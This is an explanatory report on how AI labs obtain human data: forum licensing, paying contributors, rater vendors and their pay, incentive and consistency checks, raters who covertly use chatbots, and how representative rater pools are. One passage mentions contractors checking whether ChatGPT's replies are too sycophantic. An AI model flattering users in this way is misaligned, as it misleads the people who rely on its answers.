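The Unsplash result is the strongest evidence here that AI use of people's work can reduce supply, but it supports only part of the case against licensing forum posts. Unsplash gave the dataset away, so the photographers were not reacting to a platform that kept the money, and they might have reacted more strongly to a sale. But photographers may fear that an image model will take their customers, whereas programmers who answer questions on a forum rarely sell their answers. The size of the effect may therefore be different for text.

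Contributors may also feel less resentment if they don't know how their writing is used. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had enough information and a choice. Its interviewees thought that many people online did not know how companies used their posts. If so, a platform that hides its deals may keep more of its contributors for a while, but it would risk a larger reaction when they find out.

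### Would payment help?

Reddit reported $43 million in "other revenue", which includes data licences, for the second quarter of 2026. Divided equally among its roughly 130 million daily users, that comes to about 33 cents each, and the data licences alone would come to less. If Reddit passed on a quarter of the $43 million, each user would get about eight cents.

Most users mainly read, so a platform need not split the money equally. If one daily user in a hundred wrote the posts that labs want, dividing the full amount among those writers would give them $33 each. A platform could also pay only for new contributions. If questions kept arriving at September's rate, Stack Overflow could pay $50 for each one and spend less than $600,000 a year. But the fee would attract people who use a chatbot to write hundreds of questions, so the platform would also have to pay someone to check them.

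Payment can also weaken the motives that lead people to contribute for free. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini had school pupils collect for charity door to door. Unpaid pupils collected the most, followed by those promised 10% of the donations, then those promised 1%. The small payment may have made pupils think of the work as a badly paid job. Mellström and Johannesson's *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2008) found that offering Swedish women about $7 reduced the share willing to become donors from 52% to 30%. When women could give the money to charity, the share was 53%. Men showed no significant change.

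*When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (2025) extends this worry to AI data, arguing that collection systems that neglect people's own motives get less engagement and worse data. On this evidence, paying 33 cents could be worse than paying nothing. It would probably not persuade anyone to write a careful answer, and it might make existing contributors think about how little the company values their work.

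A company already sells what contributors write on these platforms, so they are no longer giving their work to a charity. One of the most popular complaints on Stack Overflow was that contributors got nothing in return, and a share of the revenue may repair some of the damage for people who already feel exploited. The school experiment also suggests that larger payments do less harm than tiny ones. The Swedish result suggests that a platform could avoid the problem by putting the money into something contributors value, such as a fund they control. Neither experiment involved people whose donated work a company had already sold, so both are only indirect evidence about forums.

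In the best-known cases of revenue sharing, *Le Monde* gives its journalists 25% of the revenue and HarperCollins splits it evenly with its authors. These arrangements are practical because the writers are professionals who are few and easy to identify. The journalists had some power to bargain through their union, and the book authors could refuse because HarperCollins asked for their consent. Forum contributors usually have no union, and those on Stack Exchange have already licensed their posts to everyone. Neither case tests whether payment keeps volunteers writing, since journalists have salaries and book authors have contracts.

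Credit might matter more to some contributors than a very small payment. If Ching is right that experts leave because their skill no longer stands out, they need a way to show it. In September 2026, Stack Overflow brought back Developer Story, a profile where developers can display verified contributions. A chatbot that names and links to the person who wrote an answer could also send readers back to the forum. Data Leverage's *The Paradox of Reuse in 2026* (2026) explains that visits bring in new volunteers, and that early chatbots left out the links that had made search engines' use of Wikipedia more tolerable.

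However, a programmer whose chatbot has already solved the problem has little reason to post, even for credit or a share of revenue. Payment could even make substitution worse, a risk that *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) states in its title. If payment brings more good answers to a forum, labs can use them to train models that leave even fewer people with a reason to ask questions there. A platform that wanted to keep receiving contributions would therefore do better to pay for answers to questions that chatbots still get wrong. It would have to find those questions, recruit people who can answer them, and check their work, much as companies that employ raters already do.

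## Paid raters: wages, effort and checks

Several companies recruit people to write and judge text for AI labs, and these companies also check the results. Most raters are independent contractors, and many never learn which lab they are working for.

### The companies between labs and raters

Mercor started in 2023 as a site that used AI interviews to match engineers with technology companies, and moved into training data after AI developers kept asking it for professionals. In November, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of a year before, and had more than five million experts in its network. Far fewer work in any given week. The journalist Josh Dzieza, in a 2026 investigation excerpted by Longreads, gave Mercor's own figure of around 30,000.

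Mercor's main rivals are Surge AI, which recruits through the platform Data Annotation Tech, and Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's raters and claims a workforce of more than 700,000 graduates. Investors valued Surge at $25 billion in 2025, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes four groups among the better-paid raters: professionals who have been through layoffs, writers without enough work, people with full-time jobs who rate in the evenings, and new graduates with advanced degrees.

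### Advertised pay

Recruiters offer up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney, $170 for a specialist in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for a software engineer, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). A year earlier, Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy* listed Mercor roles at $20 to $185 an hour and Surge roles at up to $1,000 for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners. At the low end, Dzieza describes thousands of people tagging videos for $16 an hour.

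Few people earn the top rates for long. Slashdot put Mercor's payments to its contractors at over $1.5 million a day. Shared among 30,000 people, that is about $350 a week each, or three and a half hours at $100 an hour. (It also comes to more in a year than the $450 million revenue figure given earlier, so the two numbers probably date from different stages of Mercor's growth.)

Pay for similar work varies a lot between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, compares platforms' median advertised pay, using 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on 4 December 2026.

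| Field | Highest-paying platform | Lowest-paying platform | Platforms compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) | 15 |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | 18 |

Some of this spread exists because platforms hire in different countries. But when AITraining.jobs counted only roles open to US residents, the highest-paying platform still advertised 4.35 times as much as the lowest-paying one in the typical kind of work. For red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave so that the lab can fix it, median advertised pay ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery.

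Some of the pay gap between platforms reflects different jobs, because the categories are broad, and an advert doesn't guarantee any hours. Raters also stay on the lower-paying platforms because it is hard to get hired elsewhere. One of Dzieza's interviewees had applied for dozens of projects and got three. Raters' contracts forbid them to describe past projects in any detail, so they find it hard to prove that they deserve the higher rate.

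### Cancelled projects and unnamed clients

The interviewee Dzieza calls Katya joined a Mercor project to write prompts, ideal replies and grading criteria. Mercor paused it two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On another project, about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. Mercor had told them the work would last until the end of the year, but ended the project in early November and invited them to a new one, which was the same job at $16 an hour. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, whose account Longreads also excerpts, was hired for and fired from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

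Mercor told Dzieza that project-based contract work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and told Fowler that it gives as much notice as it can. The instability comes partly from the labs. For example, when a lab finds its model weak at chemistry, it orders chemistry data, and the vendor hires chemists. The lab pauses after the first batch to see whether the data helps. It may then want something slightly different, such as organic chemistry only, or switch vendors. The vendor keeps more people on call than it needs because idle contractors cost it nothing.

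Managers usually call the lab "the client" and give each project a code name. This protects the lab's plans from competitors, but it can also keep raters from knowing what the model is for or who will use it. When the instructions don't cover a case, raters have to guess what the lab would want.

### From choosing replies to writing grading criteria

In many of these projects, raters no longer choose between two replies. According to Dzieza, training on such choices had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable for much professional work. Models improved faster at programming, where software can test whether an answer works. Labs now pay professionals to write detailed grading criteria so that answers in law, finance or teaching can be checked in a similar way.

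One person may write a prompt and a checklist for marking replies to it, another may review the checklist, and a third may write the ideal reply. Some labs want checklists only for prompts that their model gets wrong, so the work gets harder as models improve. Before his project ended, one linguist went from submitting three or four checklists a week to about one by late 2025, because the model could find the right papers on almost any obscure language he asked about.

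A comparison costs a lab a dollar or more. If a professional paid $100 an hour spends four hours writing a set of criteria, it costs at least $400, but the lab can use it to mark any number of replies. An error in the criteria therefore does far more damage than one wrong label. But a reviewer can read the criteria and see that they are vague or incomplete, whereas a comparison records only which reply the rater chose.

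### Paying for care that the lab can't see

Moral hazard here means that the buyer pays for care it can't observe, so the rater can save effort at the buyer's expense. Careless labels look the same as careful ones, so a rater who clicks at random can earn as much as one who reads both replies before choosing one.

One remedy is to hide test questions with known answers in each batch and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Suppose a batch contains 20 test questions, and the bonus requires 14 or more right. A careful rater who matches the known answer 80% of the time gets the bonus with probability 0.91. Someone who guesses gets it with probability 0.06. If being careful costs the rater $30 a batch in time and effort, care pays only if

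(0.91 − 0.06) × bonus > $30

so the bonus must exceed about $35.

This assumes that the rater either takes care over the whole batch or guesses throughout. In practice, people can be careful with some pairs and rush the others. If care costs the same for each pair, a $36 bonus gives these results:

| Share of the batch done carefully | Chance of matching each answer | Chance of the bonus | Average bonus minus cost of care |
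|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.06 | $2.08 |
| Five-sixths | 75% | 0.79 | $3.29 |
| All | 80% | 0.91 | $2.88 |

The rater does best by rushing some of the batch. The lab would have to raise the bonus to about $52 to make careful work on the whole batch the rater's best choice.

### Checking raters against experts or against themselves

A lab that wants to measure care directly could have an expert label some of the same pairs and count how often the rater agrees. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, argue that this works badly for preferences, because a careful rater may simply disagree with the expert. In their model, a rater considers a share η of the pairs carefully and labels the rest at random. The chance that rater and expert agree is

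(1 + cη) / 2

The value c measures how strongly careful raters and the expert prefer the same reply. For a single pair of replies, it is 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½), where p is the chance that a careful rater prefers reply A and q is the chance that the expert does. If p and q are both 95%, c is 0.81, and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert about 90% of the time. If both are 60%, c is 0.04, and the careful rater agrees 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a rater who guesses.

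Liu and colleagues estimated how many of a rater's labels must be checked to tell a careful rater from a careless one. They used four preference datasets, with scores from existing reward models standing in for people's true preferences. Even an ideal test needed 100 to 500 checked labels per rater on PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, where many pairs are close calls, but far fewer on Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. If a rater labels a thousand pairs a week, the lab might have to pay an expert to redo several hundred of them. The lab could instead hire the expert to do the labeling, but it would still have to check the expert's work.

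Liu and colleagues' alternative is to show the rater some of the pairs twice. The chance of getting the same label both times is (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2, where η is the share of pairs the rater judges carefully and δ allows for careful people who change their minds. In one set of simulations they set δ at 0.02. A fully careful rater then gives the same label 99% of the time, and a rater who always guesses does so 50% of the time. If the lab repeats 50 pairs and allows two mismatches, a fully careful rater fails about 1% of the time, and a rater who guesses on a fifth of pairs passes about 8% of the time.

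The advantage of checking whether raters repeat their own labels, rather than whether they match an expert's, depends on why people disagree. Suppose 60% of careful raters choose A. If those raters always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, each will repeat their label and the check works well. But if every careful rater is undecided and picks A 60% of the time, each repeats their label only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which is no better than the expert check. Liu and colleagues use a single δ for all pairs, so their model leaves out the second possibility.

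Some careless or dishonest raters would also pass. Someone who always picks the longer reply is consistent, and so is someone who always lies in the same way to steer the model. The lab can catch people who always click the left-hand reply by swapping the order the second time, but it would need different checks for the other two.

### Bonuses or pay per correct answer

*How Humans Help LLMs* also covers how to base pay on the results of such checks. It compares a real lab with an ideal one that can see exactly how careful each rater is and pays accordingly. The real lab does worse because it must base pay on results that depend partly on luck. Raters who dislike risk want extra pay to accept that, which raises the lab's costs.

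In the earlier example, a $52 bonus is just enough to make full care worthwhile. Paying $5 for each correct test answer gives the same incentive, because full care raises the expected number of correct answers from 10 to 16, which is worth $30. The lab can lower the base wage so that average pay is the same under both schemes. But a careful rater's pay has a standard deviation of about $9 per batch, compared with about $15 under the bonus, because a wrong answer loses the rater only $5, while under the bonus it can lose the rater the full $52.

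Liu and colleagues prove that this difference grows with the number of checks, n. The lab's loss compared with the benchmark shrinks in proportion to

- 1 / √(I × n × log n) with a bonus
- 1 / (I × n) with pay that rises steadily with the test score

where I measures how much one check reveals about the rater's care. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to about 44% of its previous size with a bonus, and to 25% with steadily rising pay. No other contract can shrink the loss at a faster rate than the second. Earlier work by Frick and colleagues (2023) had found that bonuses do extremely well, but they assumed that workers choose from a fixed list of effort levels. When raters can vary their care continuously, they aim only a little above the pass mark, and more checks let them aim closer to it.

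The quality of each check matters too. For an expert check, I = c² / (1 − c²η²). When the rater labels the same pair twice, 1 − δ replaces c. If a careful rater agreed with an expert as often as InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other (72.6%), c would be about 0.45. For a rater who is careful with 90% of pairs (η = 0.9), one repeated pair with δ = 0.02 would then be worth about 18 expert checks.

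Liu and colleagues derived these results from proofs and simulations and did not test the contracts on working raters. They also show that if raters don't mind risk, pay that rises with the score can match the benchmark no matter how few checks there are. Raters who need this work to pay their rent probably mind risk a good deal, so the choice of contract should matter for them. But vendors' strongest incentive is often the threat of removing a rater from a project, which resembles a very large bonus for reaching a pass mark.

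### Test questions that look like ordinary work

Test questions are hard to choose when most pairs of replies have no agreed answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say that a test question should have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the batch. If half of all careful raters would choose the reply marked wrong, choosing it is no evidence of low effort. And raters who can spot the test questions can take care over those alone.

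They choose test questions by running a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and picking those on which it is most confident. A person can then remove any bad choices. They tried this with a 27-billion-parameter reward model on six datasets that people had already labelled. In most of the datasets, among the 10% of pairs on which the model was most confident, its choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred test questions, because raters can learn to recognise a small set.

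They then hired 90 people through Prolific, a British platform for online studies and data work. Some batches contained test questions chosen by the reward model, and others contained attention checks common in surveys, such as "Please select the first option". The researchers compared raters who got every test question right with those who missed at least one, looking at each group's accuracy on the ordinary pairs. The accuracy gap was larger with the reward model's questions, so those questions better identified the more accurate raters.

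Liu and colleagues suggest that the test questions also had a stronger influence on how raters behaved. The comparison doesn't establish this, since a better test would produce a larger gap even if nobody changed their behaviour. Finding out whether test questions make raters more careful would require comparing all raters' accuracy with and without the questions. Accuracy here means agreement with existing labels, so both the test and the outcome can count an honest minority opinion as an error.

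Very certain questions are also worse than harder ones at catching raters who skim, if another model in the same paper is right, though they are good at catching raters who guess. The model multiplies the gap between the two replies' scores by the rater's level of care, from 0 for guessing to 1 for full attention, before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. When the gap is 5, a fully attentive rater picks the better reply 99% of the time and a half-attentive one 92%. When the gap is 2, the figures are 88% and 73%.

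### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also save effort by giving the work to a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West reran a task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk in which workers summarised research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports on contractors who work on OpenAI's models through companies such as Mercor, on projects that sometimes involve more than ten thousand people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that vendors often dismissed people for it. Another admitted using it and shared what they said was their termination letter. Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. These accounts don't show how common the practice is, and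 the 2023 estimate is a poor guide to 2026 because chatbots are now much better, which makes them more tempting, but vendors also watch for their use.

Pay per item strengthens the temptation to use a chatbot. If a vendor pays $200 for a set of grading criteria that takes four hours to write by hand and one hour with a chatbot, using the chatbot raises the rater's earnings from $50 an hour to $200. Hourly pay removes that gain but rewards slow work, so vendors set target times and track what people do on their computers. Tight targets also tempt raters to use chatbots. One retail specialist told Dzieza that Mercor had cut the target for each task from eight hours to three and a half. She turned off the tracking software, asked two chatbots for a prompt they couldn't answer, and used another to make the result sound more human.

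Vendors have trouble detecting when raters use AI. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers are not allowed to use AI detectors because the tools are unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. These clues help when raters write criteria. When raters only compare responses, there is no prose to examine, and they can avoid looking too fast by waiting before they click.

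The checks described above don't help much either. A chatbot tends to give the same label twice, so a rater who uses one passes the consistency check. It should also do well on questions that another model selected as easy. A bonus based on such tests could even encourage raters to use chatbots, since that would be the easiest way to pass.

When a rater uses a chatbot without telling the lab, the lab pays the price of a human label for an AI label it could have bought for under a cent, though that label may be better than a guess. Some of the contractors Cox writes about were checking whether ChatGPT's replies were too sycophantic. If they pass the question to ChatGPT, OpenAI loses the outside judgement it was paying for.

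### Does higher pay buy better labels?

Higher pay can attract people who know more, or it can make the same people more careful. The $400 rate for a civil rights attorney mainly pays for knowledge. A lawyer may notice that a reply misstates a precedent, which an untrained rater would miss however carefully they read it.

Careless raters receive a higher hourly wage too, so it can encourage care only by giving raters more to lose if they are dismissed. Suppose a rater values the extra effort of doing a batch carefully at $30, and careless work adds five percentage points to the chance of dismissal. Care is then worthwhile only if keeping the job is worth more than $600 to the rater. If the job pays $2 an hour more than the alternative, the rater must expect more than 300 further hours of work. If it pays $30 an hour more, the threshold is 20 hours. A vendor that cancels projects without warning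 weakens this incentive, because raters have less reason to protect a job that may soon end.

There is little evidence on whether higher pay improves the quality of raters' work. In an experiment on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) found that people who were paid more completed more tasks but were no more accurate. The tasks were sorting images and solving word puzzles, and the payments were tiny, so the result may not carry over to professionals who write grading criteria. AITraining.jobs shows large differences in advertised pay between platforms, but it doesn't record how good the resulting labels are. Vendors have data that would help, but they also have a commercial reason to say that their expensive raters are worth the money.

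A lab could test fairly cheaply whether higher pay makes raters more accurate. It could hire people at one advertised rate, then tell a random half that they will earn more. Any difference in accuracy between the halves would come from the pay, because the same advert attracted both. The lab could also advertise two rates and compare the applicants to see how much pay changes who does the work. For questions of law or chemistry, it could score both groups against answers that specialists had checked. It would be harder to score them on how blunt a chatbot should be with a panicking user, where better-paid raters may only have different tastes.

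## Whose preferences the market supplies

Two careful raters can disagree about how blunt a chatbot should be, so a lab's model depends partly on which raters it hires. A group of raters is representative of a population if their judgements divide in about the same proportions as the population's would.

How well raters represent the public is separate from how accurate they are. A fair sample of the public may share a popular mistake about medicine that a panel of doctors, who don't resemble the public, may avoid. Collecting more answers from the same raters doesn't make them more representative either, because the answers still describe only those raters' tastes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) counts only 115 raters behind the 169,352 comparisons in a 2022 dataset from Anthropic, an average of almost 1,500 each.

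### Representative of whom?

Suppose a chatbot helps landlords write to tenants who are behind with the rent. The landlords who use it may prefer a stern letter. The tenants who receive the letters would probably prefer a gentler one. A sample of all adults would include both groups and many people in neither. A housing lawyer would notice if the stern letter threatened an illegal eviction. Raters from each of these pools could rank the same two letters differently.

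In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from everyone the system affects, so tenants count as well as landlords. Since a lab can't ask them all, the paper suggests borrowing methods for choosing citizens' assemblies, which are small groups that resemble the whole population. But a general-purpose chatbot affects almost everyone a little, and counting everyone affected doesn't settle how much say a daily user should have compared with someone who never uses it.

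Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a lab wants raters' judgements. Raters may be applying the developers' standards to cases the developers have no time to judge. If so, they should think like the developers, who are free to overrule them. InstructGPT fits this description, since OpenAI wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences".

Raters may instead supply evidence. A lab needs people who know about drugs to find out whether a drug is safe, and a fair sample of people to find out whether most would find a joke offensive. Or the lab may give raters authority, treating them as a small legislature whose decisions count because its members represent the public. Such a group has to be randomly chosen and representative, and the lab can't dismiss members for disagreeing with its staff.

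A narrow pool of raters is not always a defect, but it becomes one if a lab chooses raters who agree with its employees and then presents its model as reflecting the public's values. Coyne warns that such a claim can make the lab seem less responsible for harm, even though the lab made the decisions.

He also distinguishes a representative pool from a diverse one, which contains many kinds of people but not necessarily in the same proportions as the public. If a group makes up 1% of the public, a random sample of 40 raters has about a two-in-three chance of including none of its members. A lab that wants to know how its model could harm that group has to recruit members of the group deliberately.

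### A skewed pool, worked through

Suppose the public consists of two equally large groups, and 70% of the first group and 20% of the second prefer reply X to reply Y. In a fair sample, 45% of people prefer X, so the reward model should score Y slightly higher. But if 80% of the raters come from the first group, 60% of all raters prefer X (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%), and the reward model scores X higher.

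Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't correct the bias. Going from 1,000 independent labels to 100,000 cuts the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 0.3, which only makes the lab more certain of a figure that is still 15 points too high.

Testing how well a reward model predicts labels held back from training, as labs often do, doesn't reveal the problem either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which is about the effects of raters' psychological state, points out that held-back labels from the same raters share the same bias. In the example, a reward model that favours X matches 60% of the held-back labels and one that favours Y, as the public does, matches 40%, so the lab would wrongly keep the first.

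A lab that knows which group each rater belongs to can reweight the labels. Of 1,000 labels, 800 come from the first group and now count as 0.625 each (0.5 / 0.8). The 200 from the second group count as 2.5 each (0.5 / 0.2). The weighted result is 45% again, but it depends heavily on those 200 labels, so it is less precise. A standard approximation gives the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as precise:

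effective labels = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

The loss grows quickly as the pool becomes more skewed.

| Share of raters from the first group | How often the pool prefers X | Effective labels per 1,000 after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 1,000 |
| 60% | 50% | 960 |
| 80% | 60% | 640 |
| 95% | 67.5% | 190 |
| 99% | 69.5% | 40 |

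A cruder method is to randomly discard labels from the larger group until the groups are equal. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), a study of political preferences in Brazil, describes a sample of 70 people with one characteristic and 30 with another. The researchers would train on all 30 and a random 30 of the 70. In the example here, this method would leave 400 labels.

Both methods require the lab to know who its raters are, and forum vote totals don't show who voted. They also assume that the raters from the smaller group resemble the rest of it. If the only pensioners on a platform are retired programmers, weighting pensioners more heavily just gives more weight to the preferences of retired programmers.

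A lab could also train a separate reward model for each group. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the trade-off in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. One shared model is biased against groups whose preferences differ from the pool's, while separate models are noisier because each learns from less data. The researchers reduce the noise by letting the models share most of what they learn about replies and differ only in how each group weighs it. This suits a product that can treat users differently, but a lab that releases one model for everyone still has to combine the groups' preferences.

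### Where the raters come from

A platform can license only what its users have written and voted on. No comparable archive exists for people whose language or profession has no large forum. Programmers have one, but their votes mainly reflect what programmers like, which may partly explain why adding more Stack Exchange votes did little to improve WorldPM's predictions of subjective preferences.

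The mix of hired raters can change between projects. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that its raters were more likely to be White and American. For InstructGPT two years later, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), 53% of the raters were in Southeast Asia and 17% were in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had a degree. Ouyang and colleagues classified about 96% of the InstructGPT data as English. *Decoding Alignment* found no such information about raters for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later models.

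Price is one reason to recruit abroad. English is the most common language in the adverts AITraining.jobs tracks, and platforms' median rates for English work run from $12 to $160 an hour. A lab can buy about 13 times as many hours at the lowest rate as at the highest. For professional work, labs increasingly pay for credentials. But a lawyer who writes grading criteria for legal answers may also decide how long and how cautious the answers should be, and the lawyer's clients may prefer something different.

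Judgements from ordinary people are not especially expensive. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes, or about £16,000 in total before other costs. They recruited through Prolific, which offers samples that match the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. A lab can therefore buy the views of the public in those two countries, and if its pool of participants is narrow, that is mainly because of the sample it chose to buy.

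Far fewer workers are available outside those two countries. Kirk and colleagues found that Prolific's workers elsewhere were mostly in Europe and North America. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how people and models deal with factual errors, tried to balance its participants' education levels across languages, but Prolific had too few Chinese participants available to do this at scale. Many of the people who did take part were experienced AI raters, who may behave differently from ordinary users.

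Competition between labs may not widen the range of preferences much. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models' opinions with those of different social groups. Some models agreed with people more closely than others did, but the models consistently agreed more with the same groups. This could be because labs bought preferences from similar pools of people, or because all the models trained on web text.

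### Quality checks that remove honest dissent

A lab that recruits a fair sample of raters can still make it unfair by screening them with a test. On the earlier test of 20 hidden questions with a pass mark of 14, a careful rater who agrees with the answer key 80% of the time passes with probability 0.91. An equally careful rater with less common tastes might agree only 60% of the time, and would then pass with probability 0.25.

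Suppose the pool starts with equal numbers of each kind of rater. Of those who pass, 79% are the kind who agree with the key 80% of the time. If the two kinds are the two groups in the earlier example, the raters who pass prefer X 59% of the time, even though the original pool was balanced.

*You Are What You Annotate* (2023) describes a dataset whose makers removed everyone who scored below 70% on questions with known answers. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, and Coyne reports a soft cutoff of 75%. Screening raters this way makes sense if they are supposed to apply the researchers' standards, but it would defeat the purpose if they were supposed to represent anyone else.

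*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether common filters remove spammers or dissenters. Only two of the 22 datasets the researchers considered had several people answering each question and a record of who the spammers were. In one, 123 people had rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and the dataset's makers had identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, including 40 spammers. The researchers ranked people by three established measures of reliability, removed the lowest-ranked, and compared the remaining answers with those of all the genuine participants.

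Removing more than about 5% of people moved the average answers further from the genuine ones, whichever measure was used. On the Mechanical Turk survey, treating everyone as genuine was at least as accurate as any filter. The filters flag people with unusual answers, but most spammers answered like everyone else. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, while honest people varied more. The evidence covers only two datasets, and the spammers were identified by other quality checks that may have made mistakes. Still, labs that routinely drop the bottom fifth of their raters may be making their data less accurate.

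*NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method that checks for systematic disagreement between groups before estimating each annotator's reliability. In simulations, it recovered most of the minority's true answers even though the minority supplied only a quarter as much data as the majority. It was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority, and its accuracy for the minority fell by about 4% on average as the share of spam rose from zero to 25%. Dissent is hard to distinguish from carelessness when only a few people from a group have judged an item.

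A lab can avoid some of the conflict by repeating questions, which requires no answer key, or by using test questions that don't divide the groups. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) used hidden test posts on which raters from every country in the study had already agreed. Liu and colleagues pick questions on which a reward model is confident, but this helps avoid divisive questions only if the reward model learned from all the groups. A model trained on the skewed pool could be confident about questions on which the public is divided.

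### PRISM

PRISM was an early attempt to record who prefers what. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries described themselves and their values, then talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice. In 8,011 conversations, they rated replies from up to four models to each opening message. The researchers encouraged participants to raise personal values and controversial subjects, because people are most likely to disagree about these.

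The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people in the United States than overall, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. OpenAI's GPT models did worse than they had among Chatbot Arena users, but those users asked about programming much more often, so the difference reflects what people asked about as well as who they were.

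Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 people, let each group pick the model it rated highest on average, and measured how much the wider population liked it. Smaller groups were more likely to make poor choices. Groups of 100 American men made worse choices for the American public than representative groups of 100 did.

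Groups of 100 white Americans chose models that the public as a whole liked slightly better than those chosen by representative groups, but that non-white Americans liked less. A lab that looks only at average satisfaction could therefore conclude that a skewed pool is an improvement. Even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being an American participant's favourite among the models shown to them.

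The experiment tested choices between finished models, so it doesn't measure what would happen if a lab trained a model on each group's preferences. All the participants spoke English, and they were more often white, Western and educated than the world's population.

### Community Alignment

Even a representative pool of raters can choose only from the replies they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both replies on offer are secular, the raters' choices contain no information about which kind they would prefer.

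Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted to see how often this happens. They had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between four replies to everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the replies to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. The fourth was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. Then 21 models answered the same prompts.

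People's preferences varied widely within every country, but the models' English replies nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. The range of values in those replies covered only 41% of people's preferences. This figure probably exaggerates how much people disagree about ordinary replies, because the researchers wrote the options to differ in values, and their main analysis left out cases where someone picked the ordinary Llama reply.

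The result about the replies is harder to dismiss. When a model produced four replies in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values 15% of the time on average. When the researchers asked for four replies "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%. They also trained models to favour particular values, with an AI judge choosing the preferred replies. Models trained on ordinary replies barely changed, even when the replies came from 21 different models, whereas those trained on the varied replies beat their original versions roughly 70–90% of the time.

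Meta used this method to build Community Alignment, which it released openly. The raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

| | Anthropic, 2022 | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
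| Raters in samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | None | 473 | 2,215 |

At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion splits on a single question. In the other two datasets, only one person judged each prompt. The project also shows that a large company can buy broad preference data. However, it covers only five countries, and about 1,400 of its raters are outside the balanced samples.

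### How much raters' backgrounds change a model

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on different groups' ratings. The ratings came from 1,095 people recruited in the United States and Germany, who judged replies to prompts about gender. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups, and the training was repeated on seven models.

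Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was about the same. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. These differences are modest, and the subject was chosen because people were likely to disagree about it. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring, so the results also depend on how it rates toxicity and emotional awareness.

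The way the researchers handled disagreement made a bigger difference.

| What the model learned from | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

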